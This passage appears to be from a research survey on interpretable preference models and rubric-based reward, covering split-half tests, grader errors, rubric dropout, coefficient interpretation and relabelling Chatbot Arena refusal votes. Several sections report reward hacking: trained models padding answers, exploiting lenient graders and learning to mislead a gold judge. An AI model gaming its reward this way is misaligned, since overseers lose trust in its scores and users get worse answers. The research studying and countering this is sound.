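If both halves of the data favour longer responses, a preference model that scores only length passes the split-half test perfectly, even though it always selects the longest of 256 drafts. The model has one coefficient, and only its sign matters once researchers standardise the scores. Models A and B therefore give identical scores to every response, and the gap is zero at any n. The five-feature SHP model is a milder case, since it was the most stable of the discovered models but also the least accurate.

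The gold-model test could expose a preference model that scores responses by length alone, but only if the gold model doesn't also score longer responses higher. The same applies to the reference test.

The split-half test can also miss errors by the language model that rates a CPM's features, because A and B both use its ratings. If that model rates a confident falsehood highly for factuality, the response's score rises in both A and B, and the gap between them stays small. The gold-model test can catch such errors because the gold model doesn't use the ratings. A simple remedy for the split-half test would be to have a different language model rate the features for B. The gap would then include the two models' rating errors, except those they share.

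### Training against rubric scores

Neither Go and colleagues nor Bravansky and colleagues used their scores to train a language model. Training is a harder test than best-of-n sampling because it can produce kinds of responses that the original model would almost never write. Most of the recent evidence on training concerns prompt-specific rubrics, which, like these scores, combine a language model's judgements in a weighted sum.

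In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways a score can rise without a matching gain in quality. The grader may credit criteria that the response doesn't meet, or the rubric may omit something important. To measure the first, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 training steps, a panel of three stronger models regraded responses to 300 test prompts. When the grader had only just begun to credit a criterion, the researchers counted that credit as wrong if all three panel models rejected it.

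| Field | Grader | Share of new credits that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science | Weak | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine | Strong | 15–21%, with no upward trend |
| Science | Strong | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak grader, most of the improvements that the grader newly credited were therefore false. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise in the medical experiment, so using a larger model didn't solve the problem. Quality also fell on HealthBench, which used a different grader and physicians' rubrics. The score of the model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the other model kept its gain.

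The grader wrongly gave credit when a response met only some parts of a requirement, only implied what was required, or made a related claim instead of the required one. These three kinds of error were about equally common. The weak grader made about seven times as many of them as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions.

Even the strong grader couldn't make up for what the rubrics left out. When the panel judged medical responses using the rubrics, it preferred the trained model's on 85.8% of prompts, but without them it preferred the original model's on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

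Mahmoud and colleagues suspect the cause is an imbalance in the rubrics. Criteria that reward the presence of something carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that check correctness or penalise faults carried 8.6%. It is easier to list what an answer should contain than all the ways it could go wrong. Their evidence is correlational, since they didn't train a model on rebalanced rubrics.

### How much depends on the subject

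*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar reversal in medicine. Training raised Qwen3-4B's score on HealthBench's prompt-specific rubrics from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on physician-written criteria held out of training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Those criteria concern whether the response makes the right decision for the user, such as stating clearly that they need emergency care. The trained model's answers were about four times as long and often buried the decision.

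The same researchers trained separate models for other subjects. Two language models then compared the trained and untrained versions' answers without seeing a rubric. The table shows how often each preferred the untrained version.

| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

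Both judges rated the medical answers worse and the creative writing better after rubric training. They disagreed almost completely on science, so whether a researcher reported success or failure there would depend on the choice of judge. Such results can't establish a single failure rate for rubric training.

Judges can be fooled as well. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on grader errors, describes an experiment in which models trained against graders that reason before answering also learned to mislead the gold judge. Their responses won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark. The table's near-unanimous verdicts on writing could partly reflect the same problem, and ruling that out would require human readers.

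*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues, more optimistically, that training is robust to erroneous rewards. Its experiments use a stronger "golden" grader to evaluate the trained models against rubric criteria. This can show that training tolerates grading mistakes, but it can't detect harm from missing criteria. The paper's conclusion is therefore compatible with a reversal like the one Mahmoud and colleagues found with a strong grader.

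Regrading can also shrink an apparent gain. In one *Autorubric* (2026) experiment, the number of perfect scores on 81 validation prompts rose from 21 to 30 according to the grader used in training, but only from 25 to 26 according to an independent one. The independent grader marked newly generated responses, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

### What reduced the problem

In Yang, Guo and colleagues' *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the gold judge's score for medical answers peaked at 31.2% around training step 240, then declined while the training grader's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the gold score had fallen 21.5 points from its peak by step 600. A developer tracking only the training grader's score would have had no reason to stop training earlier.

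Regular checks by a stronger judge can find the peak, but they are expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no judge. They sample responses from the trained model with the rubric in its prompt, then calculate the probability it assigns to the same responses without the rubric. This probability rises as the model learns to meet the criteria unprompted. With the weak grader, it peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score and then levelled off or fell, whereas the training score rose almost to the end. However, the signal depends on the rubric, so it can't detect faults that the rubric doesn't mention.

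Yang and colleagues removed a random 30–50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step, so a response pattern that satisfied one generic criterion earned a reward only some of the time. The table gives the average gold score for an 8-billion-parameter model late in training, between steps 400 and 600.

| Criteria removed | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 29.2% | 56.8% |
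| About 50% | 30.1% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not prevent it. On science questions, the model still fell 16.4 points from its peak when about half the criteria were missing. The peaks were similar with and without dropout, so a developer who stopped training at the peak would gain little from using it. Each condition had only one training run.

Overlapping criteria weaken the protection. If three criteria express the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three disappear together only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues got better results by grouping similar criteria and removing whole groups. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated a prompt's responses lowered the late medical score to 27.0%, below the result with no intervention. Yang and colleagues suggest that this weighting concentrated training on the criteria the model was already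 exploiting.

In an ordinary weighted sum, a response can make up for a serious omission by meeting several easy criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instead groups related criteria and gives credit for a group only if the response meets all of them.

Suppose a rubric gives 4 points for telling the user to seek emergency care, 2 for saying so first, and 1 for each of five pieces of general advice. Answer A includes all the advice but mentions emergency care only at the end, so it gets 9 of the 11 points. Answer B opens by telling the user to seek emergency care and adds nothing else, so it gets 6. If the two emergency criteria form one group worth 6 points and the advice forms another worth 1, A gets 5 points and B still gets 6.

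The full method also adds a failure clause to each group. The clause describes a fault, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's credit. To see what each version rewards before any training, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured the change in score. Paraphrasing an answer changed the score by about 1 point.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Groups | Groups with failure clauses |
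|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

The weighted sum rewarded superficial additions and barely penalised removing the most important advice. Failure clauses added a large penalty for the needless test, but deleting the key advice still lowered the score by only 2.2 points. This kind of check needs no trained model, and researchers could also apply it to a fixed list of features.

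The 4-billion-parameter model scored 54.1 on the held-out physician criteria before training, 26.0 after training with the ordinary sum, and 36.8 after training with the full method. The full method therefore recovered about 38% of the drop. Having the grader score the whole checklist at once, without groups, did about as well, recovering nearly 40%. Shortening the answers by 42% had almost no effect, which suggests that length alone did not cause the drop.

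In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) found that some aspects of quality declined systematically as the total rubric score rose. Their first remedy compares responses separately on each aspect, so that an aspect with many criteria can't dominate. Their second uses an overall preference signal to identify aspects that the rubric lacks. They report more stable improvement from the first and generally better responses from the second.

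*RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in rubrics before training starts, while *MetaRubric* (2026) revises criteria during training in response to the model's errors. One such error is filling a response with empty assurances or generic safety advice, which a grader may credit even when the required content is missing. *Judging the Judges* (2026) keeps the rubric unchanged and uses disagreement among several graders as part of the training signal. This can catch individual graders' mistakes, but it will miss faults that no criterion covers.

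## Reading, checking and correcting the finished model

A developer can read the coefficients of a feature model and change any that look wrong. But the coefficients are hard to interpret, because they depend on the model that scores the features as well as on people's preferences. Go and colleagues fitted the compositional preference model (CPM) to HH-RLHF twice, once with GPT-3.5 scoring the features and once with Flan-T5. The features and the preference data were the same, but some coefficients changed size or even sign.

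| Feature | GPT-3.5 scorer | Flan-T5 scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Enough detail | 0.235 | 0.244 |
| Factuality | 0.187 | 0.227 |
| Specificity | 0.094 | 0.106 |
| Helpfulness | 0.246 | 0.037 |
| Readability | 0.184 | −0.120 |
| Relevance | 0.071 | −0.056 |
| Context | 0.043 | 0.420 |
| Individual preferences | −0.056 | −0.042 |

The rank correlation between the two versions' coefficients is only 0.27 over all 14 features, though Go and colleagues describe the order as generally consistent except for a few features. The correlation rises to 0.71 without helpfulness, readability and context, so those three features account for most of the disagreement. The feature with the largest coefficient in each version is among these three.

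The context feature's published name is "fail-to-consider-context", but a high rating means that a reply does consider context. Someone who saw only the name and the coefficient of 0.420 would conclude that people like replies that ignore their circumstances.

### How a coefficient can change sign

Sampling error is unlikely to explain the change in readability's coefficient. With 10,000 training pairs and uncorrelated features, each coefficient has a standard error of about 0.014. Correlation between features multiplies this by 1/√(1 − R²), where R is the correlation between a feature and the best prediction of it from the other features. Even if R were 0.95, the standard error would be about 0.045, while the two readability coefficients differ by 0.304.

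A more likely cause is overlap between features combined with small differences in how the scorers rate them. Suppose a model has two standardised features, ease of understanding and readability. Their correlations with people's choices are a and b, and their correlation with each other is ρ. Linear regression then gives

coefficient of ease = (a − ρb)/(1 − ρ²)

coefficient of readability = (b − ρa)/(1 − ρ²)

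Logistic regression gives coefficients of a different size but behaves similarly when the effects are small. In this invented example, ρ is 0.8 for both scorers, but scorer B gives high readability ratings to some very short replies that people reject. Its readability ratings are therefore less closely related to people's choices.

| | a (ease) | b (readability) | Coefficient of ease | Coefficient of readability |
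|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer A | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Scorer B | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.29 | −0.11 |

Replies that scorer B rates as readable still win more often than they lose, since b is positive. The coefficient is negative because b is less than ρ times a. Both models explain the same share of the variation in choices, 4.4%, so comparing their accuracy would not help us choose between the two interpretations.

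A similar shift could explain the coefficients for helpfulness and context. Both ratings partly reflect overall quality, and regression gives more weight to whichever one a particular scorer rates more informatively. A very useful feature can therefore have a small coefficient. Flan-T5's coefficient for helpfulness is only 0.037, yet its helpfulness ratings alone achieved nearly the same win rate as all 14 features.

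The regularisation penalty also affects how the model divides weight among overlapping features. Go and colleagues used cross-validation to choose between two penalties, L1 (the sum of the coefficients' absolute values) and L2 (the sum of their squares). Suppose two identical features need a total weight of 0.4. The L2 penalty is 0.08 if each gets 0.2 and 0.16 if one gets all of it, so it leads to an even split. The L1 penalty is 0.4 either way, so which feature gets the weight is arbitrary.

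A coefficient describes how the model's score changes when one rating rises and all the others stay fixed, which is rare in real text. Tracking the average ratings of the responses a model selects also shows what it rewards. Go and colleagues did this with best-of-n sampling. As n increased, ratings for detail and context rose more than ratings for readability, and context ended highest. This method shows the combined effect of all the coefficients, including the rise in features that merely tend to accompany the rewarded ones.

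### Why a coefficient doesn't identify a cause

Even a stable coefficient does not show why people chose as they did. In the model that Bravansky and colleagues fitted to HH-RLHF, the feature "includes direct references to external resources" has a coefficient of −0.103. The annotators may have disliked links. They may also have disliked replies that sent them elsewhere instead of answering. The second explanation is consistent with Movva and colleagues' finding that deflecting a question lowered the predicted win rate in this dataset.

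A third possibility is that the coefficient corrects for overlap with other features. Bai and colleagues noticed that the annotators often preferred replies with broken web links, which seems to contradict a negative coefficient. But replies with links may also get high ratings for educational content and detailed explanations, which both have large positive coefficients that the negative one would partly offset.

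To separate these explanations, researchers could add a link to some replies, remove one from others, leave the rest of the text unchanged, and ask people to choose again. A regression on existing choices cannot replace this experiment, because replies with and without links differ in many other ways.

### What each kind of list reveals

An expert-crafted list shows how much weight people give to qualities that the experts expected to matter. The weights can still be surprising, such as the slightly negative coefficient that attention to individual preferences has with both scorers. Discovered lists can reveal qualities that the experts left out, as Bravansky and colleagues' ten largest coefficients for each dataset show.

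| Raises the HH-RLHF score | Coefficient | Lowers the HH-RLHF score | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| includes educational content | 0.283 | implies a misunderstanding | −0.215 |
| is structured with clear, distinct sections | 0.206 | focuses on human behavior and nationality | −0.122 |
| provides detailed explanations and examples | 0.197 | includes direct references to external resources | −0.103 |
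| conveys a polite acknowledgment | 0.187 | uses a direct and personal address | −0.097 |
| uses parallel structure for clarity | 0.087 | uses a first-person perspective | −0.079 |

On SHP, seven of the ten raise the score and three lower it.

| Raises the SHP score | Coefficient | Lowers the SHP score | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| conveys surprise or unexpectedness | 0.217 | provides minimal detail and context | −0.172 |
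| is longer and more detailed | 0.170 | includes an admission of incomplete knowledge | −0.115 |
| employs a playful and whimsical tone | 0.159 | focuses on personal convenience and flexibility | −0.098 |
| includes broader universe context | 0.154 | | |
| employs a more direct messaging style | 0.144 | | |
| uses a definitive negative tone | 0.122 | | |
| offers a broader perspective on job treatment | 0.111 | | |

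Several of these would be useful warnings. On SHP, for example, a definitive negative tone raises the score and admitting incomplete knowledge lowers it, so a chatbot trained on this model could learn to sound certain when it isn't. An expert list limited to factuality and detail would have missed this.

Other features are tied to a particular subject. "Includes broader universe context" probably comes from discussions of fictional worlds, and what it would measure in a reply about cooking is unclear. Bravansky and colleagues acknowledge that features can be ambiguous or misleading without human context, and recommend using the method alongside human analysis.

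### Keeping, dropping or constraining a feature

Whether to keep an odd feature depends on the model's purpose. Someone using it to predict Reddit votes should keep "conveys surprise or unexpectedness" if it improves accuracy on new data. Someone using it to train an assistant should consider what would happen if every response had the feature to excess. A tone of surprise would be tiresome in most answers and harmful in medical ones.

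Dropping one feature should reduce accuracy only slightly. In Bravansky and colleagues' experiment, cutting the number of discovered features from 50 to 14 lowered accuracy by less than 0.1 points per feature removed. Dropping a feature with a large coefficient should reduce accuracy more.

If the features are uncorrelated, removing one with coefficient λ lowers the variance of the score difference between two responses by about 2λ², which allows a rough estimate of the effect on accuracy. If score differences are also normally distributed and the predicted probabilities are accurate, the 50-feature SHP model's accuracy of 67.9% implies a variance of about 1.06. Removing the surprise feature would lower the variance by 0.09 and the accuracy by about 0.6 percentage points. Removing the external-resources feature from the HH-RLHF model would lower its accuracy by about 0.1 percentage points.

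Removing a feature and refitting gives a different model from fitting with the feature and then setting its coefficient to zero. With scorer A in the earlier example, refitting without readability raises the coefficient of ease from 0.11 to 0.20, because ease picks up much of readability's effect. Setting readability's coefficient to zero after fitting leaves ease at 0.11. Setting the coefficient to zero is better for an unwanted influence such as length, because refitting without length would let features such as "provides detailed explanations and examples" pick up some of its effect.

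A developer might instead restrict a coefficient's sign, for example by requiring that the readability coefficient not be negative. If the best unconstrained value is negative, the best permitted value is zero, so the constraint has the same effect as removing the feature and refitting. Setting a positive value by hand increases the loss more. Near the optimum, the loss grows with the square of the distance from the best value, so changing a coefficient from −0.120 to +0.120 increases the loss about four times as much as changing it to zero.

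### Correcting the labels behind a feature

A standard preference model has no coefficients for interpretable features that could be changed to correct it. Movva and colleagues' method, WIMHF, can still help, because its features identify the comparisons from which the model learns an unwanted preference.

The researchers tested this on votes from Chatbot Arena (now LMArena), where refusing a request lowered the predicted win rate by 31 percentage points. In the pairs with the highest values of this feature, the voter had typically preferred an unsafe answer to a justified refusal of a toxic request. The researchers reversed the labels of up to 1,000 of these pairs, trained a reward model from Llama 3.2 3B on the relabeled data, and tested it on RewardBench 2.

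Without relabelling, the model got 8.9% of the safety questions right. Random guessing would get 25%, so it had learned from the votes to favour unsafe answers. With 1,000 labels reversed, it got 46.2% right. Its accuracy on the other parts of the test, including mathematics and instruction following, stayed within the original model's 95% confidence interval.

This is a large improvement from a small edit, but the corrected model is still far from safe. Skywork-Llama-8B, a larger reward model trained on other data, scores 94.2% on the same safety questions. Movva and colleagues also found that avoiding sexual content lowered the predicted win rate by 14 points. That effect remained after they excluded every pair with an explicit refusal, so correcting the refusal feature would not remove it. They compared relabelling only with leaving the data unchanged, so it's unclear whether deleting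 the 1,000 pairs would have worked as well.

The same votes determine a public ranking of chatbots. After the researchers reversed the 1,000 labels and recalculated the ratings, 16 of 30 models gained or lost at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

### Adjusting one coefficient for each person

A coefficient fitted to everyone's choices may have the wrong sign for some people. To measure this, Movva and colleagues used Community Alignment, which records who made each choice. They assumed that each annotator has their own coefficient for a feature, drawn from a normal distribution with mean β and standard deviation τ.

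Annotators differed most over writing in paragraphs instead of lists. This feature had a β of −0.37 and a τ of 0.42, while no other feature had a τ above 0.22. Most annotators preferred lists, but the model estimated that 18% preferred paragraphs.

The researchers then personalised only this feature. They fitted a general model to annotators with fewer than 100 annotations. For each of the other annotators, they used one to 16 conversations to estimate an adjustment to the paragraph coefficient, with a penalty that kept the adjustment small unless the evidence was strong. AUC on that annotator's remaining conversations rose by up to 1.1%, with the largest gain at 16 conversations. When the researchers used only a few conversations, choosing those with the clearest difference in formatting worked better than choosing at random.

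The gain is small, and Movva and colleagues accept that a black-box method might achieve a larger one, but their approach lets developers control which preferences are adapted to each user. Preferences about environmental sustainability also varied between annotators, and differed by country and political views. A developer may want to adapt formatting to each user but not the treatment of political subjects, and can leave the coefficients for political subjects unchanged.

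### Editing a reward model through its units

SARM, the reward model that Zhang and colleagues built around a sparse autoencoder, allows a similar adjustment for everyone at once. They made such an adjustment in their causal test, where increasing the weight of one safety-related unit raised the scores of good responses to safety prompts.

Multiplying a unit's weight w by c changes a response's score by (c − 1)wz, where z is the unit's activation on that response. Suppose a safe response scores 0.10 less than an unsafe one, and the unit's activation is 50 on the safe response and 0 on the unsafe one. With a weight of 0.0008, similar to those Zhang and colleagues published, c must exceed 3.5 for the safe response to score higher.

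Any other response with the same activation also gains 0.10, whether or not it should. For example, increasing the weight of the "ethical considerations" unit would also reward stock offers to answer further questions.

Zhang and colleagues report the edit's effect as a shift in the distribution of scores, so we can't tell how many comparisons it corrected. SARM was already right on 91.3% of RewardBench 2's safety questions, which left limited room for improvement.

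### Using units to clean preference data

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, used autoencoder units to find preference pairs worth removing. They trained reward models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 safety-related pairs, then trained a sparse autoencoder on each model's hidden states. To find units related to safety, they gave each unit a contrast score:

s = (h⁺ − h⁻)/(h⁺ + h⁻ + C)

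Here h⁺ and h⁻ are the unit's total activations over all preferred and all rejected responses, and C is the average of h⁺ + h⁻ across units. C stops rarely active units from getting extreme scores. If C is 100, a unit with totals of 300 and 100 scores 0.4, while one with totals of 3 and 1 scores only 0.02.

GPT-4o rated how relevant the units with the strongest contrast were to safety, and the researchers kept the 32 with the highest possible rating. To score each response, they added the activations of units that were more active in preferred responses, subtracted those of units more active in rejected ones, and divided by the response's length. They then removed the pairs in which the preferred response looked least safe relative to the rejected one by this score, and retrained the reward model on the rest.

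The table shows accuracy on the safety and chat parts of RewardBench after removing 4% of the pairs, which gave the best safety results.

| Pairs removed | Safety, 1B | Safety, 3B | Chat, 1B | Chat, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3% | 94.9% | 89.4% | 89.1% |
| Random 4% | 93.0% | 94.3% | 91.1% | 92.7% |
| 4% chosen by the reward model's scores | 92.8% | 94.5% | 88.8% | 91.9% |
| 4% chosen by safety units | 94.2% | 96.5% | 90.8% | 90.9% |

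Choosing pairs by safety units raised safety accuracy by 1.9 and 1.6 points, which is only about a dozen of the 740 safety comparisons in each case. The method also beat both alternatives at every removal rate from 2% to 10%. However, Shi and colleagues report two different safety results for the 3B model with 8% removed, 95.95% in one table and 94.83% in another. That difference is more than half as large as the main gains. Removing random pairs improved chat accuracy more than the method did.

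Removing more than 4% brought no further gain. Shi and colleagues suggest that larger cuts also discard rare borderline cases that the reward model could learn from.

A unit's description can be misleading. GPT-4o described the unit with the strongest contrast as detecting content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material. But its contrast score of +0.59 means it was more active in the preferred, supposedly safer responses. It may detect harmful subjects in general, including in responses that condemn them.

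A more serious limitation is that the method uses the labels to classify units as safe or unsafe, while GPT-4o rates only the units' relevance. This is reasonable when annotators usually preferred the safer response. In Chatbot Arena votes, however, a refusal unit would be more active in rejected responses, so the method would count it as unsafe. It would then tend to remove the pairs in which voters preferred a refusal, making the problem worse. The same ranking could also help someone damage a reward model, so developers should control who can edit the labels.

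### A checklist for a finished model

1. Refit the model with a second scorer. Readability changed sign between GPT-3.5 and Flan-T5, so a sign that depends on the scorer is poor evidence about people.
2. Refit it on several random samples of the data, and interpret features that overlap heavily as a group. Two models can divide the weight differently and predict equally well.
3. List each feature's own relation to people's choices beside its coefficient. Flan-T5's helpfulness ratings worked well alone despite a coefficient of 0.037.
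4. Print the meaning of a high rating beside each feature's name. Without it, the coefficient for "fail-to-consider-context" appears to mean the opposite.
5. Read pairs with high, middling and low values before accepting a description or proposing a cause. A unit described as promoting harmful material was more active in the preferred responses.
6. Check which ratings rise as selection gets stronger, and decide whether more of each would be welcome. A model fitted to SHP would penalise admissions of incomplete knowledge.
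7. Look for groups of people whose coefficient has the opposite sign. About 18% of Community Alignment's annotators preferred paragraphs, although the average coefficient favoured lists.
8. Decide which safety behaviours are desirable without consulting the labels. Chatbot Arena's votes would mark justified refusals as a fault.
9. After any correction, measure accuracy on the intended behaviour and on everything else, and compare it with a random change of the same size. Removing random pairs improved chat accuracy more than removing those that the safety units selected.
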